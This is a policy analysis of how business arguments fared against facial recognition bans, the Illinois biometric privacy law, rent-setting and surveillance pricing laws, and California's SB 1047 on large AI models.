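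The predicted harms were partly real. The City of Baltimore's *Baltimore City Code* defined "face surveillance" as a process that helps in "identifying or verifying" a person, so paying by face at a checkout would have been illegal. But the code exempted security systems designed to prevent unauthorised access to a place or an electronic device, which probably kept hotel-room locks and car doors legal, and perhaps cash machines. According to Route Fifty's *What One City Hopes to Learn by Pausing Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), Burnett's example of what he wanted to stop was a company tracking customers around its store. The council was worried about identifying people but also banned most verification. Deleting "or verifying" would have met much of the letter's objection while still banning the tracking Burnett wanted to stop.

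SIA's press release *Baltimore City Council Advances Extreme Ban on Facial Recognition Tech* (2021) made the small-business argument more directly. In it, Erickson said that "local businesses and residents" stood to lose the most. He had an unexpected ally in EFF, which had sponsored Daniel Bernstein's encryption lawsuit. EFF also opposed bans on private use and preferred to require people's consent.

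The council passed the ordinance by 13 votes to 2 on 8 June. The two opponents, Yitzy Schleifer and Eric Costello, cited the security of financial transactions and software that helps hotels spot human trafficking, according to the Security Industry Association (SIA)'s *Baltimore City Council Votes to Approve Extreme Ban on Facial Recognition*. The argument about banks may have persuaded them, or given them a reason for a vote they would have cast anyway. SIA asked the mayor to reject the ordinance and appoint a commission, but it became law in August. A business that broke it committed a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to 12 months in prison, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Baltimore City's Ban on Facial Recognition Now in Effect* (2021).

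The ban expired on 31 December 2022, according to the law firm Hunton. "There isn't political will to maintain a permanent ban," Burnett told Baltimore Beat in *Baltimore could see more surveillance as facial recognition technology moratorium ends*. The city had just recorded more than 300 homicides for the eighth year in a row, and Burnett said many of his colleagues had accepted that the city needed more tools against violent crime.

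The police had lobbied hard against the ban, although it did not stop them from using facial recognition. The state controlled the police department, so the city could not restrict the department's searches of the state's image database. The police said the ban prevented them from acquiring new technology, as Burnett had said it would.

The end date greatly helped the opponents, because the ban would lapse unless Burnett won a new majority to keep it. In 2023 he proposed milder rules that would require businesses to register with the city and post a sign, and would let the police use the technology only for serious crimes. He had already scaled the proposals back after advice from the city's law department, Government Technology reported, and two committees discussed them without voting, according to Biometric Update's *Baltimore considers bills to restrict facial recognition use by police,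 businesses*. The sign rule treated anyone who walked in as having consented, which gave shops a fairly cheap way to comply.

### New Orleans and the police

New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in December 2020, a month after reporters revealed that the department had used it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. The ban covered only government use, so the small-business argument did not apply.

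The crime argument succeeded in New Orleans. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the city council voted 4 to 2 to let the police request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). Two months earlier, EPIC (2022), a privacy group, had joined a coalition letter arguing that the technology had no demonstrated effect on crime, but the council sided with the mayor and several civic groups.

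The next dispute, in New Orleans, concerned police use of privately run cameras. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, had put more than 200 facial recognition cameras at businesses and homes. Until 2025 it sent the police live alerts when a camera matched someone on a list. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reported that Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick asked the council to allow such alerts and said the department had "seen the benefit". A ban on government use restricts what the police may do with the cameras but leaves them up, while a ban on business use would take many of them down.

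Councilmember Oliver Thomas withdrew the proposal in September 2025 after several postponements, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). That left the 2022 rules in place. Concern about crime had led the council to allow searches after a violent offence, but it did not lead the council to approve live alerts in 2025.

### New York's unfinished bill

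Since 2021, New York City has required shops and venues that collect biometric data (measurements of the body, such as face or fingerprint scans) to post a sign saying so. Two 2024 bills would have gone further. Int 217 would have banned biometric recognition of customers in places open to the public, and Int 425 would have banned it for tenants and their guests in apartment buildings.

Biometric Update's *Bills to ban facial recognition spark lively debate in New York council* reports that Robert Tappan of IBIA made the small-business argument to the council. He said that small grocers lose money to shoplifters and that a ban would take away a defence, so some would close and their neighbourhoods would become "food deserts" with nowhere to buy fresh food. Each step is possible, but the argument depends on small grocers already using facial recognition, or being close to it, and the debate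 has mostly been about large users: the supermarket chain Wegmans, Macy's and Madison Square Garden.

The 2024 bills failed, and Councilmember Shahana Hanif reintroduced the business ban in January 2026 as Int 213. At a hearing in March, the Manhattan Chamber of Commerce argued that a ban would fall hardest on small, minority-owned and immigrant-owned shops that cannot afford guards. The announcement of its testimony, *Chamber calls on NYC Council to regulate, not ban, biometric security tools* (2026), includes no figures for how many such shops use the technology or how much theft it prevents. The Chamber proposed requiring customers' consent while treating security uses separately. The plan depends on this separation, because a shoplifter is unlikely to consent.

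Large employers made a different case. In *New York City Council Committee on Technology Int. 213-2025* (2026), the Partnership for New York City warned of fraud and slower entry to stadiums, and complained that the bill would forbid even services that customers choose. The same objection had been raised in Baltimore, and it was again reasonable, since Int 213 covers verifying customers as well as identifying them.

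Retailers' arguments about theft did not persuade many members at the hearing, according to Biometric Update's *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance*. Lane (2026) reported in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that by 14 August the bill had 28 sponsors in the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had not endorsed it. On 13 November 2026, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns for the ban, was still calling on the council to pass the bill.

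Madison Square Garden did more than anyone to help the bill's supporters. It had used facial recognition to turn away lawyers from firms that were suing it, including a mother who was chaperoning a Girl Scout troop. That made it harder for other businesses to present the technology as purely a defence against thieves. The venue responded to the August rally by saying that people have always recognised each other's faces and now do it electronically. This is the nearest thing in the facial recognition debate to the "banning math" argument, because it treats the software as so ordinary that restricting it would be absurd. Both arguments overlook scale, since software can check every visitor against thousands of strangers and a doorman can recognise only a few hundred regulars.

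Wegmans also prompted two counties elsewhere in the state to act. In Erie County, Legislator Lawrence Dupre first proposed requiring signs but decided that a sign did little more than give stores permission (Next City, *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back*, 2026). The county legislature voted 7 to 3 for a ban and did not pass a rival bill that required only signs (WBEN, *Biometrics ban passed by county lawmakers*). At the signing on 26 May 2026, Dupre said the law was not about "thwarting loss prevention methods", apparently the objection he most expected (WRVO, *Poloncarz signs Erie County's biometrics privacy law into effect*, 2026). Monroe County, where Wegmans has its headquarters, voted unanimously in September to require signs (Fanelli, *New law will require Monroe County stores to declare use of facial recognition software*, 2026).

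### Innovation claims and crime claims

Claims about innovation and convenience had little visible effect on any of these votes. Baltimore's council heard a long list of useful products and still passed its ban 13 to 2. Facial recognition can speed up checkout, but shoppers can already pay by card and banks can already use passwords, so members could vote for a ban without feeling that they were taking much away.

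Lawmakers find arguments about crime harder to reject, at least when the police make them. New Orleans loosened its ban during a surge in violence, and Baltimore let its ban lapse after another year of more than 300 homicides. Retailers have had less success citing theft. This may be because theft frightens people less than murder, or because lawmakers trust supermarkets less than police chiefs. Timing may also matter, since both reversals came in 2022, when politicians of both parties were talking about crime. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

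An argument can also persuade a council without being correct. Neither the police nor the retailers offered these councils good evidence that facial recognition reduces crime, while opponents could point to high-profile mistakes. Lane notes that the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology after its system repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters. In the Baltimore area, police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022 for an assault he had not committed, after software picked him out from grainy footage. Supporters of the technology could reply that officers also ignored other evidence, including the victim's statement that Sawyer was not the attacker.

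### Illinois and the price of a scan

SIA also warned New York about "devastation to businesses in Illinois", and here the industry had a much stronger case. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private company must tell people in writing that it is collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of the face or hand, explain why and for how long, and get their written consent. The law doesn't ban anything a shop is likely to want, but people can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. It exempts financial institutions but not small firms.

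The law also covers verification, and many of the lawsuits came from workers who clocked in by scanning a finger. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court made suing easier by ruling that people need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. The case concerned a 14-year-old whose thumbprint the Six Flags amusement park had taken for his season pass.

Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her finger to see her pay statements and use the company's computers. She said the company had required this for years before asking for her consent. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in her case, by four votes to three, that every scan was a separate violation.

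White Castle estimated that up to 9,500 workers could claim and that damages could exceed $17 billion. At $1,000 per negligent violation, one violation per worker comes to $9.5 million. Reaching $17 billion would take about 1,800 scans per worker, or under four years of scanning a finger twice every working day. Counting every scan as a violation would also have been ruinous for small firms. An employer with 50 workers who each scanned a finger four times a day would have faced about $50 million in damages in a single year.

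White Castle and the business groups that supported it warned the court of "annihilative liability". The majority replied that the law's text was clear, that judges seemed to have discretion to award less, and that the legislature should look at the problem. White Castle was never likely to pay $17 billion, and it settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, close to the figure for one violation per worker. But the threat alone would have forced a small employer with $50 million in potential liability and no money for a trial lawyer to settle on whatever terms it could get.

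The legislature passed an amendment, and Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's data in the same way now commits one violation, so that person can recover once. For the employer with 50 workers, potential liability for negligence fell from tens of millions of dollars to $50,000. The amendment also confirmed that people can consent with an electronic signature. Companies must still get consent, and people can still sue without proving harm. The amendment did not exempt small businesses or give firms a grace period to correct mistakes. Federal trial judges at first disagreed about whether the new limit applied to lawsuits already filed.

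The Illinois amendment is the clearest case in which a claim about the cost to business persuaded legislators on biometrics. They had a specific figure, a sentence to fix and a request from the state's highest court, and they could make the fix without giving up the privacy rule. Opponents of the Baltimore ban had listed products but given no costs. New York may face the same problem as Illinois, since the bill before its council would let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. Unless the final text says whether every scan counts as a separate violation, New York's judges will have to decide the question on which White Castle lost.

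## Pricing algorithms: rent-setting software and personalised prices

In the fight over rent-setting software, the tenants' side had the persuasive number, as employers did in Illinois. A 2024 White House study estimated that pricing algorithms could add as much as $136 to the monthly rent in Denver, according to Bisnow's *Polis Vetoes Colorado Bill Targeting Rent-Setting Algorithms*. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, still vetoed a ban on the software. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed one less than five months later, and a federal judge has since blocked part of it on free-speech grounds.

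Algorithmic pricing means using software to recommend or set prices. Legislators have mostly targeted software that competing sellers share, which may push up all their prices, and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses a customer's personal data to set the price that customer sees. Tan (2025), in *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing*, counted 10 state bills on pricing algorithms in 2024 and 51 in the first half of 2025. About half of the 2025 bills concerned rent.

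### How rent-setting software works

RealPage, a Texas company, is the main target of the rent laws. Its software uses a building's data on vacant flats and leasing activity, along with rents at other properties, to recommend rents each day. According to RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), each landlord can adjust more than 100 settings to fit its strategy and can reject any recommendation.

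Critics object that the software combines confidential data from competing landlords and so helps them keep their rents in line, as The Journal's *Colorado's governor vetoes landmark ban on rent-setting algorithms* reported. RealPage denies that it has ever helped anyone fix prices. It says that no customer can see another's data, and that current versions use no private data from competitors to recommend rents. Its statement about current versions leaves open what earlier versions did, which is the main subject of the antitrust lawsuits.

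Private data matter because the advertised rent isn't always what tenants pay. A landlord who needs tenants may advertise $1,600 and then offer a discount. Rivals can't see the discount in the listings, but software with access to everyone's leases can account for it.

Suppose two landlords, Ana and Ben, own 100 similar flats each and have no other competitors. All the numbers in this example are invented.

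| Monthly rent | Flats Ana lets | Ana's monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 94 | $141,000 |
| Both charge $1,600 | 90 | $144,000 |
| Ana $1,500, Ben $1,600 | 100 | $150,000 |
| Ana $1,600, Ben $1,500 | 85 | $136,000 |

Ana earns more by charging $1,500 than $1,600, whatever Ben charges this month. Ben faces the same choice, so both charge $1,500, although each would earn $3,000 more if both charged $1,600. This is ordinary competition, and it benefits tenants.

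Now suppose both landlords buy software that reads both sets of leases and recommends a rent of $1,600 to each. Ana considers a secret $100 discount. She would earn an extra $6,000 a month until Ben matched it, and then $3,000 a month less than if she had kept her rent at $1,600. If Ben took six months to notice, she would end the year $18,000 ahead. But the software would use her new leases to lower Ben's rent within a month, so she would end the year $27,000 behind. Both landlords therefore keep charging $1,600, although they have never spoken. As a result, 180 tenants pay $100 a month more than they would have without the software, and eight more flats stand empty.

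The example favours the critics, because two landlords own the whole market. If there were 200, Ben would hardly notice Ana's discount, and the software would have much less power to keep rents up. So it matters what share of a city's flats use the same software. RealPage says its share is very small in New York State and in every city there. Its clients nationwide include huge landlords who together oversee millions of units, but you can't work out the share in any one city from a national total. Pooled data can also lower rents, for example by showing an overconfident landlord that the neighbours are charging less.

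The White House figure for Denver depends on a similar question, whether landlords who share the software price jointly in practice. The president's economists used a model of the rental market to estimate how much more these landlords could charge if they set rents jointly instead of competing. RealPage says landlords don't set rents jointly, and if so, the estimate is too high. The company blames high rents on a housing shortage and says its software often recommends a lower rent because landlords want to keep their buildings full. But a shortage and joint pricing could both be raising rents, and a shortage makes it easier for landlords to hold out for more.

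### Colorado's veto

Colorado's House Bill 25-1004 would have barred companies from selling algorithmic tools for setting rents. It would also have barred landlords from using such a tool, but only if they knew or should have known that others were using it in a rent-fixing scheme, according to Tan. Legislators amended the bill to let landlords use public information, Westword reported. Democrats passed it on party lines a year after a similar bill failed, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 29 May 2025.

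Polis, who had signed Colorado's broad AI law a year earlier despite misgivings, supported the bill's aim. In his veto letter he called it "especially egregious" for large landlords to exploit renters with algorithms. But he wrote that the state's antitrust law already prohibits collusion, and he offered to help strengthen its enforcement. He wanted the state and federal investigations to finish first. Denver7's *Reactions to Polis' veto of rent-setting algorithm ban vary* quoted his "grave concerns" about driving away companies whose software draws on "multiple data sources". He also thought a ban might remove a tool that identifies vacancies and push housing providers out of Colorado.

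The point about existing law is weaker than it looks, because antitrust prosecutors generally have to prove that competitors agreed on something, and Ana and Ben never agree on anything. But Polis had a fair reason to wait, because Colorado had joined the federal lawsuit against RealPage and was already arguing in court that existing law covered the software.

Polis said he might support a later bill that separated collusive from non-collusive uses of competitors' private data. Westword's reporter objected that the bill already made this distinction, because it allowed public data. But Polis was asking legislators to permit some uses of private data, which the exception for public data did not do. The "knew or should have known" test came closer to what he wanted, but it protected only landlords, not the companies selling the software.

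His warning about housing providers is an unusual version of the competitiveness argument, because existing flats can't be moved out of Denver. But investors can build new ones elsewhere, which would raise Denver's rents over time. Whether a ban would deter them from building there depends on what the software does. If it raises rents, a ban makes building less profitable, but the software's critics are right about the harm. If it doesn't, investors have less to lose from a ban. The argument works best if the software saves landlords money in some other way, such as by filling empty flats faster, which is roughly what Polis had in mind when he wrote about "reducing market friction".

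The Colorado Apartment Association had defended the software as a critical tool for measuring the housing market. RealPage praised Polis's "courageous leadership" and said the veto would benefit "Colorado renters and housing providers alike". "Housing provider", like "small business", can mean anything from a couple who let their basement to a company with 50,000 flats. The Community Economic Defense Project, a Colorado nonprofit that defends tenants against eviction, and the American Economic Liberties Project, a national advocacy group, condemned the veto.

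The National Apartment Association, a landlords' lobby, also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Five Democratic senators asked RealPage whether it had helped get a moratorium into that year's tax bill. The company said it had not, but that it preferred a consistent approach over a "patchwork" of state and local laws.

### New York's ban and the free-speech suit

Hochul signed New York's ban on 15 October 2025, and it took effect on 15 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). It goes further than the bill Polis vetoed. It covers software that analyses public or private rental data and recommends rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels to landlords. The law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement. The state therefore doesn't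 have to show that landlords actually agreed with each other, which is hard to prove under existing antitrust law.

RealPage sued on 26 November 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). In its request for an injunction, the company made the small-business argument on behalf of landlords who are not its typical customers. It said the law could stop "mom-and-pop style landlords" from using ChatGPT to analyse online listings, and that one of the bill's sponsors had conceded that it "may" do so.

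This is a good argument, because New York's law covers public data and an owner of three flats who asks a chatbot what to charge is using software to set rents. The requirement that the owner act knowingly or recklessly gives some protection, but the owner would need a lawyer to know how much. Legislators could fix the problem fairly easily and still keep the ban on pooling private data. Colorado's exception for public information would have covered most of what this owner does with the chatbot.

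RealPage also came close to the "banning math" argument. techyes' *RealPage is suing to block New York's law* quotes the company accusing New York of trying to "prohibit the use of math and publicly available information" in advising landlords. The objection about public information is much stronger than the one about math. Any cartel has to do some arithmetic, and that doesn't make it legal. But a law against advising a customer using facts that anyone can look up looks like a limit on speech.

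The legal dispute was partly about which test the court should apply. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Restrictions on commercial speech, such as advertising, get intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between the law and its goal. RealPage argued that strict scrutiny applied because the law singles out recommendations by their content. It said that New York could pursue actual collusion under existing law, and that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, had already investigated its software and dropped the matter.

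James replied that the law regulates conduct, not speech. Her office described a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which a central company coordinates competitors who need not deal with each other directly (MLex, *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge*, 2026). She also argued that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than they could in a competitive market (Multifamily Dive, 2026).

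On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the provision against landlords who set rents on the software's recommendations. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech, even though software generates them, and found that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she called it a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. The order is preliminary, and RealPage did not get the stricter test it wanted. In the Bernstein encryption case, Judge Fletcher had protected code because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Caproni's ruling protects a program's recommendations to paying customers, which are a much more common use of software.

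James asked the court to reconsider and lift the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage opposed her request in late October.

Retailers were less successful with a speech argument against a milder New York law. The 2025 law requires a seller who sets prices with an algorithm and personal data to state, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued on the ground that the state was forcing its members to speak, and lost, as Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* explains. The trial judge used a lenient test that courts apply when the government requires a business to disclose facts. In its *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026), the federation asked a federal appeals court to rule that this was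 the wrong test. For now, a state takes less legal risk by requiring a seller to disclose an algorithm than by banning the algorithm's advice.

### City bans and the antitrust cases

By July 2025 at least eight cities had passed rules on rent-setting software: Berkeley, San Diego, San Francisco, Minneapolis, Jersey City, Philadelphia, Providence and Seattle. RealPage sued Berkeley, claiming that the city had violated its free speech. Tan reports that Berkeley then began to reconsider its ordinance and that Portland paused work on a similar one. The cost of defending a law in court is largely fixed, like the cost of complying with one, so it takes a larger share of a small city's budget than of New York State's. A company that sues one city can therefore discourage others without winning a ruling.

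The antitrust cases have moved towards settlement. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, and eight states had joined by the time of Polis's veto. In November 2025, days before RealPage sued New York, the company and the department agreed on a proposed decree that would allow only narrow uses of other properties' private data. Newsday reported that landlords agreed to pay $141 million to settle a class action.

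Some states are still pursuing RealPage. In July 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents, because the private settlements bar those claims, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District also has its own case in a local court, where the judge has cancelled the jury trial date of 29 March 2027, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reported. A settlement can limit what the software does from now on, but it doesn't establish whether the software raised rents in the past, which Polis said he was waiting to learn.

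### Surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing raises a different worry from Ana's case, where all the tenants pay the same inflated rent. Two customers may pay different prices for the same thing because the seller has guessed how much each will pay. Sellers may base this guess on browsing history, location, income or family size. Dynamic pricing, by contrast, changes the price for everyone as demand or time changes, as airlines did long before they had much data on individual passengers.

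Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited. Her examples include a news outlet's finding that hotel booking sites charged San Franciscans more than Midwesterners for the same New York rooms. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit in which California prosecutors accused it of showing shoppers lower prices in the car park than in the store. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company who said that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Campaigners have long accused the supermarket chain Kroger of surveillance pricing, which it denies. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about the practice.

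Maryland and Connecticut passed bans on personalised pricing early in 2026, before these questions had been answered. On 23 July New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed the Fair Price Protection Act, which she promoted as a way to protect grocery shoppers. It stops businesses from using personal information to charge people different prices for identical products. The Senate had passed it 22 to 14 and the Assembly 51 to 20, with one abstention, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

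The New Jersey law also bans new electronic shelf labels for a year while a state agency studies them. These small screens replace paper price tags, and critics fear they make it too easy to change prices. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) described the freeze as the first of its kind. Stores that already have the labels can keep them, which probably helps chains that installed them early and holds back shops still saving up for them, so a small grocer would have a reasonable complaint here.

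New York's state Senate approved a ban on digital price tags twice in 2026, but the legislature passed only the main pricing bill, Campbell (2026) reported. California passed broad restrictions in 2025 on pricing algorithms that competitors share, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* (2025). Its surveillance pricing bill was still pending on 6 August 2026, when a lawmaker was making a final push before the session ended, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* (2026). On 13 November Smalley named New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland as the states with bans, which suggests that the push failed.

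### Colorado again

Polis vetoed a second pricing bill, House Bill 26-1210, on 2 June 2026. It would have stopped companies from using personal data to set individual prices for goods such as groceries, and stopped companies such as Uber and Lyft from using it to set different pay for different drivers, the Miami Herald reported. It was not the narrower rent bill he had invited. Only Democrats voted for it. They had launched it as part of their cost-of-living programme, according to The Colorado Sun's *Polis vetoes three progressive bills* (2026). Representative Javier Mabrey, a sponsor, said that companies were using people's phone data to decide what to charge for plane tickets, groceries and a sick child's medicine.

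Business groups told Polis that the bill would cover ordinary discounts. Richards (2026), in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, wrote on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that it could disrupt "routine" practices that help consumers. Polis largely agreed. Colorado Politics (2026) reported that he was "troubled" by a broad approach that could discourage "perfectly acceptable" technology, including technology that saves people money. He also pointed to another bill from that session, on automated decisions, which he said would make unfair prices and wages easier to detect.

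EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) answered that the bill had exempted a long list of discounts. In both vetoes, Polis accepted the bill's aim, objected to its breadth and pointed to other law that would partly achieve the same aim. Supporters of the rent bill also rejected his criticism. Denver7 reported that Zach Neumann, a co-founder of the Community Economic Defense Project, said the bill was already clear enough.

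### Discounts, small grocers and New York's bill

New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026. It forbids businesses from using personal data, such as purchase history, real-time location or inferred household size, to set individual prices. Dynamic pricing that doesn't use personal data stays legal, with disclosure, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill "a ban on savings" that would make it illegal to offer someone a coupon, as PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reported.

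That is an exaggeration. The bill expressly allows coupons, loyalty programmes, subscription prices and standard promotions, including discounts for veterans and older people, according to the law firm Olshan (2026). The Business Council of New York State makes a narrower claim, that the wording would prevent companies from giving *certain* discounts to specific customers on the basis of their data. That is probably right, since a personal discount is a personal price. If a shop sells shampoo for $10 and sends a $2 coupon only to a customer who it predicts from her data is about to shop elsewhere, it is charging her $8 and its loyal customers $10. A law that banned personal prices but allowed every personal discount would have no practical effect, because a shop could raise its list price and give everyone a different coupon.

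The choice is between discounts that anyone can get by qualifying and discounts that an algorithm assigns to selected shoppers. Losing the second kind would hurt some shoppers. If a shop that charged bargain hunters $8 and loyal customers $10 had to charge everyone $9, the ban would cost each bargain hunter $1 and save each loyal customer $1. Poorer shoppers may well be among the bargain hunters, which is the strongest argument for the Business Council's position. But they may also be the people with a low phone battery and no other way home, whom an algorithm could charge more. Retailers could help settle this by publishing who receives their personal discounts and how large they are.

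The Business Council launched a six-figure campaign on 18 November against the state bill and a similar one in New York City, according to *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026). James, whose office helped write the state bill, disputes the council's reading of it. Her spokeswoman said voters had just delivered "a mandate for affordability" and the council should bring its questions to her staff "instead of running to the press". The council was still urging a veto on 1 December, according to *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* (Bolt, 2026).

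The opponents' best-known slogans were about shoppers' savings rather than the survival of small shops. In the facial recognition fight, by contrast, Robert Tappan had warned the New York City Council that small grocers would close. One likely reason for the difference is that a corner shop that charges everyone the shelf price has little to lose from a ban on personalised prices. The companies with the most to lose hold large amounts of customer data, and few voters feel protective of them. By warning that coupons will disappear, a large retailer can speak for its customers, much as a software vendor can speak for corner shops by warning that they will close.

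It did not persuade the City Council, which passed the city's ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. Julie Menin, the speaker, had not endorsed the facial recognition ban by August, but she sponsored this one and rebutted objections from companies such as Uber, according to *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026). The city can fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. The council also addressed the coupon argument by exempting loyalty programmes, buy-one-get-one-free offers and discounts for students and veterans.

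Supporters of the state bill have complaints too. The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) objected to exemptions for particular industries and to a change before the vote that removed people's right to sue. Only the attorney general could bring cases, so retailers would avoid mass litigation like that faced by White Castle in Illinois. New York governors can negotiate amendments to a bill when they sign it, and both sides hope that Hochul will change the text. Campaigners want her to restore the right to sue but fear that she will weaken the ban.

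Devlin lists the One Fair Price Act among the laws most vulnerable to the reasoning in the RealPage ruling, because it may restrict what pricing software can recommend. If Hochul signs it, retailers will be able to cite that recent ruling as precedent in a free-speech challenge. She has until 31 December 2026 to decide.

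## California's SB 1047: a bill for the largest AI developers

Unlike New York's pricing bill, which would reach any shop that sets personalized prices, California's SB 1047 targeted only companies that train the most expensive AI models. Its opponents also said that it would hurt small businesses. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that a model would need roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing one for the bill to cover it.

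### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average rental prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and those operations cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

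Before training a covered model, the developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down the training and every copy under its own control;
- write a safety protocol, follow it and publish it with sensitive parts removed.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision.

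The bill would also have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers and required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check who their biggest customers were.

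The attorney general could sue a developer for damages or ask a court to order changes. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent danger, the developer could also face a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation.

### What changed between March and August

The March draft covered more companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), it had no dollar figure and also applied to any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The small-business argument was right about that draft, because as training methods improved, a small company might have built such a model cheaply and been covered.

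Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener amended the bill several times. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the last large set of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Objection | Earlier draft | Final bill |
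|---|---|---|
| Small developers would cross the line as training got cheaper | 10^26 operations or similar performance, at any cost (March) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Start-ups that fine-tuned a model would become its developer | 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost (June) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Founders could go to prison over a mistaken forecast | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Statements of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
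| A new regulator would be costly | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| The standard of safety was too vague | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |

Some amendments made the bill stricter. An earlier draft exempted developers who could certify, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed and deleted the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and run tests. The committee also made outside audits mandatory.

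Anthropic asked for many of the August changes and then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

### A restaurant, a start-up and a laboratory

A restaurant that uses a chatbot for its invoices does not train an AI model, so it has no duties under the bill.

A start-up that spends $1 million on fine-tuning an open model (one that anyone can download and modify) buys 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuning. Even if computing became 30 times cheaper, its spending would still be far below the $10 million threshold. The start-up has no duties under the bill, although the company that released the original model may have some.

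A laboratory that spends $150 million on training gets 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the bill covers it. The laboratory faces a penalty of up to $15 million for a first harmful violation and up to $45 million for a later one, on top of any damages. If it spent $3 million (an invented figure) on lawyers, testers and auditors, its training costs would rise by 2 percent.

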